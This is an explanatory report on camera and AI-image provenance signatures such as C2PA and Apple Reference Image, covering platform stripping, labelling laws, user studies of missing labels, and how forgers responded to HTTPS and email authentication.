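Apple (2026) has two objections to systems based on C2PA. They attach their records after capture, so an attacker who compromises the software at any point in the chain can get a valid signature on false pixels, and viewers can't tell. The records can also link a picture to a particular device or person, which is dangerous for some photographers. The core C2PA standard doesn't require a name, so how far the second objection applies depends on how each maker issues its certificates and what else its devices record.

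Apple moved the first signature into the camera sensor. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Before the launch, Apple briefed Sam Gregory, who works with WITNESS, a human rights group that began building trusted camera apps about fifteen years ago.

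A photographer who wants a reference image switches to a special mode. The sensor restarts in a state in which its own software cannot alter the pixels, and it signs the raw data before passing it on. The phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom and focal length. The phone also collects a time-stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and another after the shot, so the photographer must have taken the picture between the last two. The signed bundle stays on the phone as a "digital negative".

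If the photographer then chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. The servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to turn the raw data into a viewable picture, and sign the result. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. The photographer also keeps the ordinary photo and can edit it freely, but a person erased from it will still appear in the reference image.

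Gregory calls Apple Reference Image the most reliable capture method yet for showing that a photo reflects reality. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers asked what the signature proves if someone photographs a screen. Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud and can revoke a fraudulent image, or all images from a sensor whose pictures look wrong. However, Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the analysis looks for pictures of screens.

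Reference Image will do little to raise the honest signing rate in the near future. It works only with the main camera sensor of two expensive phones, and the photographer has to choose it before taking the picture and then choose to develop the negative. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports that Apple launched it with restrictions in China and the EU. Because the system is separate from C2PA, a tool that looks only for Content Credentials will not recognise a reference image as signed. Apple has promised that viewers from other companies will come later.

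These choices also affect what a missing signature means for each phone. An unsigned picture from an iPhone 18 Pro was most likely taken in the normal camera mode. An unsigned JPEG that supposedly came straight from a Pixel 10's camera app needs more explaining, because that app signs by default.

### What happens to a signature after upload

C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect manifests from being removed completely. Pictures routinely lose their manifests when platforms resize them. Unless the platform writes a new manifest that declares the change, the resized copy has a broken signature or none.

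The major platforms differ in what they do with the records they receive:

- **LinkedIn** shows a badge but strips the credentials from the files it serves.
- **YouTube** displays credentials to viewers, according to C2PA's deployment guidance.
- **TikTok** announced in 2024 that it would read credentials in order to label AI-generated uploads.
- **Facebook and Instagram** use them for the same purpose. Their owner, Meta, said in 2024 that it would look for C2PA and IPTC markers in images from other companies' generators. Instagram still missed most of the AI-made posts in Indicator's March 2026 audit.
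- **X** joined the coalition in 2021, when it was Twitter, but World Privacy Forum did not find it on the list of steering committee members in July 2025.

TikTok and Meta read credentials mainly to find AI-made content. A label based on an AI credential raises the AI-label rate even if the platform then discards the file's signature. When a platform looks only for signs of AI, a signed genuine photograph gets no label, and its signature disappears without viewers learning that it existed.

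Publishers lose signatures as well. C2PA cites the New York Times as one of many publishers that remove metadata from their images, and a delivery network probably broke the signature on IPTC's one altered file. World Privacy Forum describes a large delivery network with an optional setting that preserves credentials. When the setting is on, the network keeps the existing record and adds a signed note if it resizes the image; otherwise it always discards the record. Because such networks serve images for many sites, one company changing its default could raise the share of signatures that survive faster than years of camera sales could raise the number of devices that sign.

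C2PA's remedy for stripping is to store a second copy of the record elsewhere. In its example, a photojournalist's picture loses its record on social media, and a reader who wants to know more uses a browser plug-in to search for it. The reader's software derives an identifier from the image, such as a fingerprint, and sends it to a look-up service that news organisations run. The service shows the matching pictures and their stored records, and the reader compares the pictures by eye. This can work only if someone chose to store the record. The picture also still looks unsigned to anyone who doesn't search, so few recovered records will count towards the honest signing rate until viewing software searches automatically.

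### What viewers see when there is no credential

C2PA's interface guidance suggests a warning when a record is valid but its signer isn't on a supported trust list. The warning would tell users that the software can't verify the signer's identity, perhaps with a yellow or red badge. If someone edited a signed photo in an unsupported program, the guidance suggests showing the camera's record with the message "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance."

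The guidance doesn't specify a message for files that have no record. Viewers see the pin icon on signed files and nothing on the rest, just as Chrome users once saw a padlock on HTTPS pages and nothing on HTTP pages.

Some software also hides valid records. World Privacy Forum reports that one early adopter displays credentials only when the signer's certificate authority is on C2PA's trust list. On that service, a photo signed with a certificate from an unlisted authority looks the same as an unsigned one.

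C2PA has given conflicting advice about unsigned files. In its explainer, it says that signing is optional, that it does not intend "a two-tier media ecosystem", and that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it uses the standard. But in its deployment guidance, it advises caution about unsigned files. Read literally, that advice applies to more than 99% of the images in IPTC's crawl.

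The explainer fits the current numbers better, but part of its reasoning is weak. C2PA argues that because the specifications are open to everyone, people should infer nothing from whether a file uses them. But the easier it becomes to sign, the fewer innocent reasons remain for not signing, just as a blank label on one of Grossman's boxes of apples counts against the seller because labeling is free. Unsigned pictures are protected from suspicion today because hardly any genuine picture carries a signature. If signing became normal, a missing signature would count as evidence against a picture, whatever the coalition intended.

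The interface guidance doesn't tell software to warn about unsigned files, so the World Privacy Forum's argument that the system already counts a missing signature against content is hard to sustain for what viewers see. The group also acknowledges that the standard can rate a record "well-formed" or "valid" without rating it "trusted", so some honest signers' records aren't simply marked as failing.

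The group's concern is stronger for automated systems than for labels. The group reports that one early adopter uses credentials when enforcing its advertising policies, but not that the company penalises advertisements that lack them. A system that ranks or screens content could score unsigned files lower without showing anyone a warning, so the person who posted the file would have no message to dispute. The interface guidance would not apply, because it governs what people see.

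### Laws that require marking

The European Union and California have both passed laws that require some content to be marked. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems and the people who use them. California's AI Transparency Act, which the state expanded in October 2025 through the bill AB 853, also covers platforms and camera makers.

| Law | Who must act | Duty | Start date | Rate it can raise |
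|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide generators of images, audio, video or text | Mark output so that software can detect that it is artificial | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | AI-label rate |
| EU AI Act | Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 | AI-label rate, if the disclosure is a credential |
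| California | Generators with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer a visible label, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 | AI-label rate |
| California | Large platforms, with more than two million monthly users | Detect and show standard provenance data, and do not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 | Both |
| California | Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices | Offer a hidden record of the device and time in new products, on by default | 1 January 2028 | Honest signing rate |

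Neither law requires Content Credentials, so a company can use a watermark instead. A watermark affects the AI-label rate only if the viewer's software can read it. The EU's requirement also covers text. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, reports that the rules led Anthropic to watermark the text its models generate. He objects that a mark meaning only "some AI was used" doesn't distinguish someone who needed help with English from someone who set out to deceive.

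The EU rules contain no comparable duty for cameras, so they can raise the AI-label rate but do almost nothing for the honest signing rate. California's rules apply first to generators, then to platforms, and finally to recording devices. For at least the first 16 months, the main legal pressure on makers is therefore to mark artificial content, and signing genuine photographs remains voluntary.

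If the laws work as intended, a missing signature could for a time be slight evidence that a picture is genuine, because many forgeries would carry an AI label while hardly any genuine pictures would be signed. The more forgers remove the label, the weaker that evidence will be.

California's platform rule could change both rates, because a platform that stops stripping provenance data preserves records from both cameras and AI generators. The rule covers only data that follows a widely adopted standard, and only where keeping it is technically feasible, so a platform may still argue that its compression makes preservation impractical.

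The device rule will take longer to have an effect. It applies only to devices that a maker first produces for sale in California from 2028 onwards. If people replaced a quarter of their phones each year from then, and every new phone signed photos and videos by default, half of the phones in use at the start of 2030 would still be older ones not covered by the rule. Bystanders' pictures would stay mostly unsigned for several years after signing became standard on new phones.

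## How people read a missing label

A careful reader can use the likelihood ratio to judge how far a missing signature should change a belief, but few readers reason that way. In experiments with web pages, headlines and pictures, people often failed to notice that a label was missing. Sometimes they trusted an unlabelled item more because the items around it had labels.

### Signs that vanished unnoticed

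In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter, Rachna Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University. Each person sat alone at a laptop and logged in to the bank's website several times to look up small facts, such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a customer with a test account, and 20 of them were told that this customer worried about security. The researchers' software kept every connection safe but made it look more and more suspicious.

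The software first removed "https" and the padlock from the password page. All 63 people whose actions the researchers could verify typed their passwords anyway, including 27 who were using their own accounts.

One study removed the picture that each customer of a bank had chosen to appear above the password box. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. This in effect declared that the bank signed its login page, so a missing picture should have been close to proof of a forgery. The researchers replaced the picture with a notice about an upgrade, which a forger could have written just as easily. Of 25 people using their own accounts, 23 logged in.

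Finally, a full-page warning replaced the password page and advised people to close the site. Eight of the 22 people still in the own-account group carried on.

Everyone saw the clues in the same order, and some people may have grown suspicious by the third, so the study can't show how much better the full-page warning works than a missing padlock. All but six of the 67 participants were students, and those who played a role took more risks than those with their own money at stake. The bank's advice to look for the picture may also have drawn attention away from the padlock. Still, nobody in any group withheld a password when the padlock disappeared.

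Chrome's engineers later ran a much larger test on people who didn't know they were in one. They studied Extended Validation certificates, for which a certificate authority checks the legal identity of a site's owner. At the time, browsers showed the company's name beside the web address of sites with these certificates. For two weeks in January 2019, the engineers hid the name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019, *The Web's Identity Crisis*). Each group included millions of installations.

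Researchers measured whether people left a page sooner, submitted fewer forms, used saved card details less often or downloaded fewer files when the company name from the site's certificate was hidden. Most of these measures did not change. People who could see the name opened the panel behind it more often, and one of the 20 most visited sites with such certificates lost a few visits when the name was hidden. The test could not detect subtler caution, such as typing a throwaway password. All the sites were genuine, so carrying on did no harm, but people would probably have reacted just as little to a perfect copy of one without the company name.

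One reason may be that people never learned what a missing label looks like. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, by Felt, Reeder and colleagues, reports a 2015 survey that used a browser extension to question 1,329 Chrome users just after they had visited a page. Most of those asked about the green padlock had at least a basic idea of its meaning, but many of the 596 asked about the white symbol on HTTP pages did not know what it was for. The volunteers were mostly young men who followed technology news, so the general public probably understood less.

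### Silence in a laboratory game

A person who overlooks a missing padlock draws no conclusion from it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, studied a simple game in which it is easy to see when information has been withheld. One player, the sender, has private information and decides whether to reveal it to another, the receiver, who then acts. If receivers reasoned like the buyers of Grossman's apples, nearly every sender would reveal their information.

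In the disclosure game, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders gained by withholding. Suspicion is easier to justify in the game than in news, because the receiver knows that the sender has something to reveal, while a newspaper reader can't know whether a bystander's phone could sign a photo.

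Jin and colleagues found this misplaced trust when players got no repeated feedback. A mail service gets plenty of feedback, because its users report spam and complain about lost mail. Someone scrolling past news pictures seldom finds out which ones were false, so they have little chance to learn how much a missing signature should count against a picture.

### When warnings make other headlines look true

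After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false stories. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) examines how such tags affect stories without them. A reader may suppose that fact-checkers have not reached an untagged story, or that they have checked it and found it true. The more likely the second explanation seems to readers, the more credible they find the story.

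In a model based on Bayes' rule, a missing warning always raises the reader's belief, however often they think fact-checkers work or make mistakes. AI labels work the same way in the formula for a missing signature.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw no tags, while the other saw the "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. On a 0-to-100 scale, the tag lowered ratings of the headlines that carried it by 3.2 points and raised ratings of the untagged ones by 1.1 points, whether they were true or false. When the researchers asked some of the second group what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that someone had checked the headline and found it true.

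The second experiment more closely resembled a feed with two kinds of label. It asked 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw no stamps. Another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group saw those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines. The instructions explained the stamps to everyone who would see them. The table gives the share of unstamped headlines that people would consider sharing and the likelihood ratio that follows from the design.

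| Stamps in use | How much a missing stamp should multiply the odds that a headline is false | Would share, false headline without a stamp | Would share, true headline without a stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" only | 0.25 | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 1 | 26.9% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines. That was the right direction, because a missing stamp was good evidence of truth. Only four of the 20 unstamped headlines were false, compared with half of all 32. The effect extended to those four false headlines. The figures measure willingness to share rather than belief, so they can't show whether people moved far enough.

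Adding the "TRUE" stamps made a missing stamp uninformative and removed the bonus for unstamped headlines. The proportion of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. But sharing of these headlines also fell below the level in the group that saw no stamps, by about three points for false headlines and nearly six for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people consider more than accuracy when they share, such as how a false story would make them look.

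The experiments used American political headlines, hypothetical sharing, and an unrepresentative sample of participants. They lasted a few minutes and labeled a large share of the false items, which real platforms rarely do.

### AI labels and implied authenticity

AI labels on some images may make the unlabelled ones look real, which is called an implied authenticity effect. C2PA's display guidance warns of this effect, and the evidence on headlines gives reason to expect it. The literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Telling viewers that many AI images have no label may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

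Many experiments on AI labels can't detect whether labelling some content changes how people read unlabelled content, because they compare a labelled item with the same item unlabelled. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which supports general claims better than the volunteer panels used in most earlier work. Half of the sample read a text labelled as AI-generated and half read it unlabelled. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. Nobody in this kind of experiment judges an unlabelled item beside a labelled one, so it measures only how a label affects the item that carries it.

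*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that an earlier experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues used only images that were both AI-generated and misleading, so it could not show what happens to a real photograph with a false caption. Such a photograph would never get an AI label, and it might seem more credible because other images around it have one. The paper also reviews research in which people took "AI generated" as a description of how an image was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" as accusations of deceit.

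How people treat a label can also depend on the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes a study in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and told them that AI had written some of them. Attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A label may therefore have little effect on readers who think every picture in a feed has the same origin.

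Pennycook and colleagues calculate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than about a third of false headlines, the tags could increase belief in false news overall, because the many untagged stories would gain more belief than the few tagged ones lost. In their second experiment, a tag cut the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points and a missing tag raised it by 6.4, so the two effects balance when 32% of false headlines are tagged. The ratings in the first experiment balance at about 26%.

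Indicator's audits found AI labels at rates near or below these levels, on about a third of test posts in October 2025 and one in seven on Instagram in March 2026. If AI labels worked like the stamps, Instagram's might have made viewers more trusting of fakes on balance. That is very uncertain, because an AI label doesn't call a picture false, and viewers who know how rare labels are should infer less from a missing one. Pennycook and colleagues make the same reservation about headlines. Labels would do net harm mainly where people overestimate how many fakes the platform catches.

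### Incomplete and invalid credentials

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested Content Credentials. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with seven images and two videos, most from the archives of the fact-checking site Snopes. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts, this time with an icon on each picture that opened a panel showing who had signed it and how they had edited it.

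About half the participants saw a normal icon on every post. The others saw some posts marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the picture in a program that doesn't update the record, and some marked "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these labels, because real platforms seldom explain theirs. The table shows the average change in trust between the two rounds. "Honest" posts are those whose claims were true.

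| Icon on the post | Honest posts | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed where every icon was normal | +0.05 (not statistically significant) | −0.24 |
| Normal, in a feed with all three icons | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

A normal record helped people recognize some fakes. Trust in composites, deceptive pictures assembled from several others, fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points because the panel showed the original images.

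The other two icons hurt honest posts about as much as misleading ones, or more. An incomplete record is not evidence for or against a picture's claim, and Feng and colleagues had expected it to leave belief in the claim unchanged. An invalid record justifies some suspicion, but people who saw that icon on an honest post ended up with less accurate beliefs than before. Comparisons between groups also showed a loss of trust, so the fall was not just an effect of asking people twice. A genuine news article lost 0.48 points more trust with the incomplete icon than with a normal one, and another article lost 1.13 points more with the invalid icon.

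Participants seem to have read a label about a picture's credentials as a judgment of the picture itself. One wanted "incomplete credentials" changed to "something more condemning of the information", such as "unreliable source". Others asked for green, amber and red marks to tell them what to trust. On average they rated their own understanding at 4.1 out of 5, so they probably would not have looked for an explanation. The researchers tried 18 combinations of icon and wording and found no significant differences in trust between them.

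The evidence is limited, even with 595 participants. The figure for honest posts with incomplete records rests on a single news article. It came from a well-known outlet, and people trusted news posts more to begin with, so trust in it had further to fall than trust in the misleading posts. Everyone was also seeing the icons for the first time, right after an illustrated guide to them, and a couple of people said they would have missed the icon without the guide. On a real feed, more people would overlook it and the effects would be smaller. C2PA funded the study, and BBC and Adobe staff were among its authors, but the results are not favorable to the coalition's design.

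Every post in the second round had an icon, so the study did not test the bystander's case of a picture with no record at all. The closest substitute is the incomplete icon. The results for that icon, together with the browser studies, suggest that how an interface presents missing information matters more than the fact that it is missing. People mostly overlook an empty space where a mark might have been, but if the interface fills it with a message such as "no credentials found", many will probably read the message as a criticism of the picture, even if the wording is neutral.

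### AI labels, camera labels or both

Where the visible label means "AI-made", as on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, viewers will probably trust unlabelled pictures slightly more. That small increase in trust is justified at present, but viewers may extend it to deliberate forgeries, whose makers can remove the label.

A label that means "camera-made" should have little effect on how people judge unlabelled pictures, because most viewers won't notice that it is missing. Viewers are right to ignore a missing label while so few genuine pictures are signed. If nearly all genuine pictures were signed, a missing label would be a reason for suspicion, but viewers would probably still ignore it, as people have ignored a missing padlock on a bank's website. They would need a warning, or software that checked for them.

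When both labels are common, the second headline experiment is the best guide. The bonus for unlabelled pictures will probably disappear, and a small penalty may replace it. That penalty would apply to the bystander's photograph even if unlabelled pictures were no more likely to be fake than others.

Content Credentials use the same pin icon for AI images and photographs. Someone who takes the pin as a sign of quality, as Feng and colleagues' participants tended to do with the icons in that study, could trust a labelled AI image more than a genuine photograph with no pin.

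## How forgers respond when signing becomes normal

Most people scrolling through a feed don't notice a missing signature, so a forger who only wants to fool them gains little by adding one. Forgers have more to gain from signing once software or careful editors start acting on missing signatures. Phishers, who build fake websites and emails to steal passwords and money, have already faced this change, first from browsers and then from mail services. By 2021, more than four in five phishing sites used HTTPS.

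### What a signature is worth to a forger

Suppose 1% of pictures are forged and no forger has a signature yet. If only 0.2% of genuine pictures are signed, a careful reader gives an unsigned picture a 99% chance of being genuine. A forger who obtained a signature would then gain at most one percentage point of belief. If 95% of genuine pictures were signed, the most a forger could gain would be 17 points, and at 99% it would be 50. The forger gains more because unsigned pictures have lost credibility, even though a signature proves no more than it did before.

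Each forger who signs makes signing less useful to the others. If half of all forgeries carried valid signatures, the gain from signing when 95% of genuine pictures are signed would fall from 17 points to about 9, because there would be fewer fakes among unsigned pictures and a few more among signed ones. When 99% are signed, the gain would still be about 33 points, enough to justify considerable effort by forgers.

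Enforcement suddenly increases what forgers gain by passing authentication. Once a mail service refuses every unauthenticated message, a scammer earns nothing from mail that fails the check, so all of the scam's proceeds depend on passing it.

Forgers also differ in what they stand to gain. Someone who makes a joke picture won't bother with a signature, while an office that fabricates evidence of a massacre may spend months getting one. Forgers will therefore probably sign the most harmful forgeries most often, and a check for missing signatures will mostly catch careless forgers.

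### The forger's options

| Response | Cost | Risk of discovery | Credibility gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the forgery unsigned and blame stripping | None | Low, because the file has no signature to trace | Same as any other unsigned file, so it falls as signing spreads |
| Get a signature in a name the forger controls | Low for websites and email | High after the first complaints, but the forger can switch to a new name | Enough to avoid warnings and refusals |
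| Misuse or compromise a signing device | High, until someone publishes a method that others can copy | Low for a single picture, higher once the maker learns of the flaw | High, because the record names a real camera |
| Sign a staged scene or a photographed screen | Actors and props, or a good screen | Low from the file alone | High, and the signature is genuine |

Forgers can plausibly blame a missing signature on stripping because stripping is so often the real cause. This excuse will become less convincing as more platforms preserve signed data. It already fails for a file that supposedly came straight from a declared signer, because the forger can't blame a social network and an editor can ask the signer for the original.

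For media, a self-made certificate gains the forger little, because viewing software should report that the signer is unlisted. A forger who wants a trusted signature can buy a phone that signs by default, because nobody checks who is holding it. The forger then has to get the camera to capture a false picture, or tamper with the camera.

### Phishing sites with certificates

The share of phishing sites using HTTPS rose from under 5% at the end of 2016 (Anti-Phishing Working Group [APWG], *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2018*, 2018) to 49% in the third quarter of 2018 (CircleID, 2018) and almost three-quarters by the end of 2019 (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2019*). PhishLabs, a security company, counted the sites, and APWG, an industry body that collects reports of phishing, published the results. The table shows these figures beside Chrome's warnings.

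| Period | Phishing sites using HTTPS | Where Chrome showed "Not secure" |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | Under 5% | Nowhere on plain HTTP pages |
| Third quarter of 2017 | 25% | HTTP pages that asked for a password or card number |
| Second quarter of 2018 | 35% | Also on HTTP pages when someone typed into them |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% | Every HTTP page |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | Almost 75% | Every HTTP page, in red when someone typed |
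| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 84% | Same |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 82% | Same |

The share of phishing sites using HTTPS rose by at least 20 points in the three quarters after Chrome began to warn about HTTP pages that ask for passwords, the kind phishers build. It rose by only 10 points over the next three quarters, then by 14 in the quarter when Chrome began marking all HTTP pages. The timing is consistent with phishers trying to avoid the warnings, although free certificates were also spreading during those years.

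APWG offered two other explanations in 2018. As more honest sites adopted HTTPS, more of the sites that phishers hacked already had a certificate. Phishers also got certificates for their own domains, even though their pages would have worked without one, because they believed that HTTPS made a page look legitimate. APWG thought they were right, and blamed confusing browser labels. Chrome removed the word "Secure" that September, which reduced that benefit somewhat, but phishers still had a reason to get a certificate, since it let them avoid the warning.

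APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records* reports that 84% of phishing sites used HTTPS by the end of 2020, compared with 66.8% of all websites. Sites without HTTPS were only about half as common among phishing sites as among websites in general, so missing HTTPS was mild evidence that a site was legitimate. But nearly all real banks used HTTPS by then, so a bank login page without it was still very suspicious.

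Phishers mostly used the cheapest kind of certificate. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021), 94.5% of their certificates were domain-validated, which means the authority checked only that the applicant controlled the domain. PhishLabs found 11 phishing sites with Extended Validation certificates, which require an identity check, and all 11 were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. The identity check may have kept phishers from getting these certificates. They also had little reason to try, since Chrome's experiment had shown that visitors hardly reacted when the verified company name disappeared.

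In *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021) found serious conflicts between the security practices expected of certificate authorities and what the authorities actually did. They thought these conflicts might be a main contributor to the surge in HTTPS phishing.

The last figure in the series, 82%, comes from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021). APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2021* (2021) omits the HTTPS count, as does the newest edition, for the second quarter of 2026. More recently, SecurityBrief UK quoted the security chief of Zscaler, which sells tools for inspecting encrypted traffic, as saying that 95% of phishing now hides in encrypted traffic, in a report based on data from October 2025 to March 2026. Zscaler measured traffic that passed through its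 own systems, so its figure doesn't extend the APWG series, but it gives no sign that phishers have gone back to HTTP.

### Phishing mail that passes the checks

Scammers can pass all three email checks by sending from their own domains, so authentication was a weak sign that a sender was honest, even when many small senders still lacked it. In older Microsoft figures, 6% of messages that passed SPF were spam, compared with 13% of messages from domains with no SPF record. The odds of spam were only about 2.3 times as high without a record as with a pass.

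*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) reports an even weaker signal in company mail from 2020 and early 2021. Only 10.4% of phishing emails passed DMARC, but more than half of the clean ones didn't pass either. Phishing emails were therefore less than 1.8 times as likely as clean ones to lack a DMARC pass. In a classifier trained on the data, authentication had less weight than any other kind of feature.

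More recent phishing passes far more often. The security company Darktrace detected over 32 million phishing emails in 2025, and 70% of them passed DMARC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. In the third quarter of 2025, 87.46% of all messages passed, according to Cloudflare data compiled in TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026*. By these figures, phishing is about 2.4 times as likely to fail as mail in general. At Gmail's 2013 adoption rate, the ratio would have been about 12 if no forger had authenticated.

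The rise from 10.4% to 70% probably overstates how much scammers changed, because the samples come from different companies' customers. Darktrace's 70% may also be high because customers' mail services had already refused messages that failed DMARC, which would leave Darktrace with mostly phishing that passes. That effect would itself be a result of enforcement. Cloudflare, which also sells email security, reports that 89% of unwanted messages passed authentication checks, though "unwanted" covers more than phishing.

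Some of this mail comes from lookalike domains, which differ from a real company's by a letter or an added word. These datasets don't count lookalikes separately, but figures for newly created or scammer-registered domains give an idea of the scale. Darktrace traced 1.6 million of its 2025 phishing emails, about 5%, to newly created domains. Among business email scams, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get money, 16.3% involved domains the scammers had registered, according to Global Security Mag's *Phishing Attacks Rise in the Third Quarter of 2020*. Many other scammers use ordinary Microsoft or Google accounts, and their mail passes because those companies authenticate it.

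Scammers then rely on the message, rather than the address, to convince the recipient. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes a gang known as Scripted Sparrow, which sends companies fake invoices for executive coaching. Below the invoice is an invented email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the company's executives. An accounts clerk may pay such an invoice without ever looking at the domain. Other scammers have begun to swap the sender's name and the subject line, presumably because filters look for executives' names in the sender field.

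### What authentication did stop

DMARC made it much harder to send mail from someone else's exact address. For years, criminals had often posed as HMRC, the British tax authority, and offered fake tax refunds from addresses ending in @HMRC.gov.uk. HMRC (2016) credited DMARC with cutting phishing emails by 300 million that year. According to UKAuthority, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that messages spoofed from @gov.uk addresses fell consistently during 2017, and an average of 44.1 million messages a month failed verification.

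In the same findings, HMRC was still the government body with the most spoof websites. Criminals could no longer forge its email address, but they could still use its name and logo, which DMARC does not protect.

*PiMRef* (2025) reports that only 10% of the phishing emails in one open collection forge the sender's address. The paper presents a tool that detects the other 90% by comparing the organisation an email claims to come from with the domain that sent it. The tool would miss a forgery sent from the organisation's exact domain, but the paper assumes an enforced DMARC policy has already stopped those. The 10% may understate how many scammers try exact forgery, since emails that a mail service refuses are less likely to end up in a public collection.

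These results suggest that if CBC declared that it signed every news picture, a forger could no longer pass off a fake as a file straight from CBC. But the forger could still sign it as "CBC News Desk" with a certificate from an unknown authority, or put CBC's logo on an unsigned picture and post it where viewers see no credentials.

### Nikon's certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon launched its Authenticity Service in new firmware for the Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. The fault lay in how the camera handled multiple exposures, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains, so nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography.

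Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and announced the suspension the next day, in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon wrote to registered users later that month to say it would also stop issuing new certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued for the service.

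Revoking a certificate works only if checking tools check for revocation. Horshack found that other checking sites kept accepting the falsified pictures, and PetaPixel and heise online's *Photo news* both say that Nikon could not solve the problem alone. A forger can send a target to any tool that still shows a valid result.

Where the revocation did take effect, it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Suppose owners of a camera model have signed 10,000 genuine pictures before forgers use a flaw to sign ten false ones. If the maker revokes everything, about 0.1% of the affected pictures are false, compared with the 1% assumed for pictures in general. But viewers whose software reports a failed check are likely to trust all of them less, as people in the experiment by Feng and colleagues trusted honest posts less when they were marked "invalid".

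Nikon's service had run for little more than a week, so the flaw probably affected few pictures. A similar flaw in a phone that had signed pictures by default for two years would cast doubt on far more.

### Revoking by date

Time-stamps can keep some genuine pictures valid after a signing key is stolen. Under the approach C2PA describes, a maker can revoke only the signatures made after a certain date, and signatures with a sound earlier time-stamp remain valid indefinitely. If a thief steals a key in June, the maker can reject signatures made with it from June onwards and still accept time-stamped pictures from May.

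To set a cutoff date for trusting signatures, the camera maker has to know when the problem started. If the date is too late, some forgeries remain valid, and if it is too early, honest work is discredited. Nikon had no safe date to choose because the faulty function arrived in the same firmware as the signing service. Even a well-chosen date doesn't help photographers whose genuine pictures fall after it.

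C2PA also lets the signing software record that a certificate was in good standing at the time of signing, so a viewer's software need not look this up later. This helps people without a connection and avoids telling the certificate authority which pictures someone is checking. However, software that relies on the stored record will miss any later revocation.

### The Pixel camera and security levels

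Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, reported that the Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security level that C2PA's conformance programme defined. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that an AI-generated image could carry a valid credential from that app.

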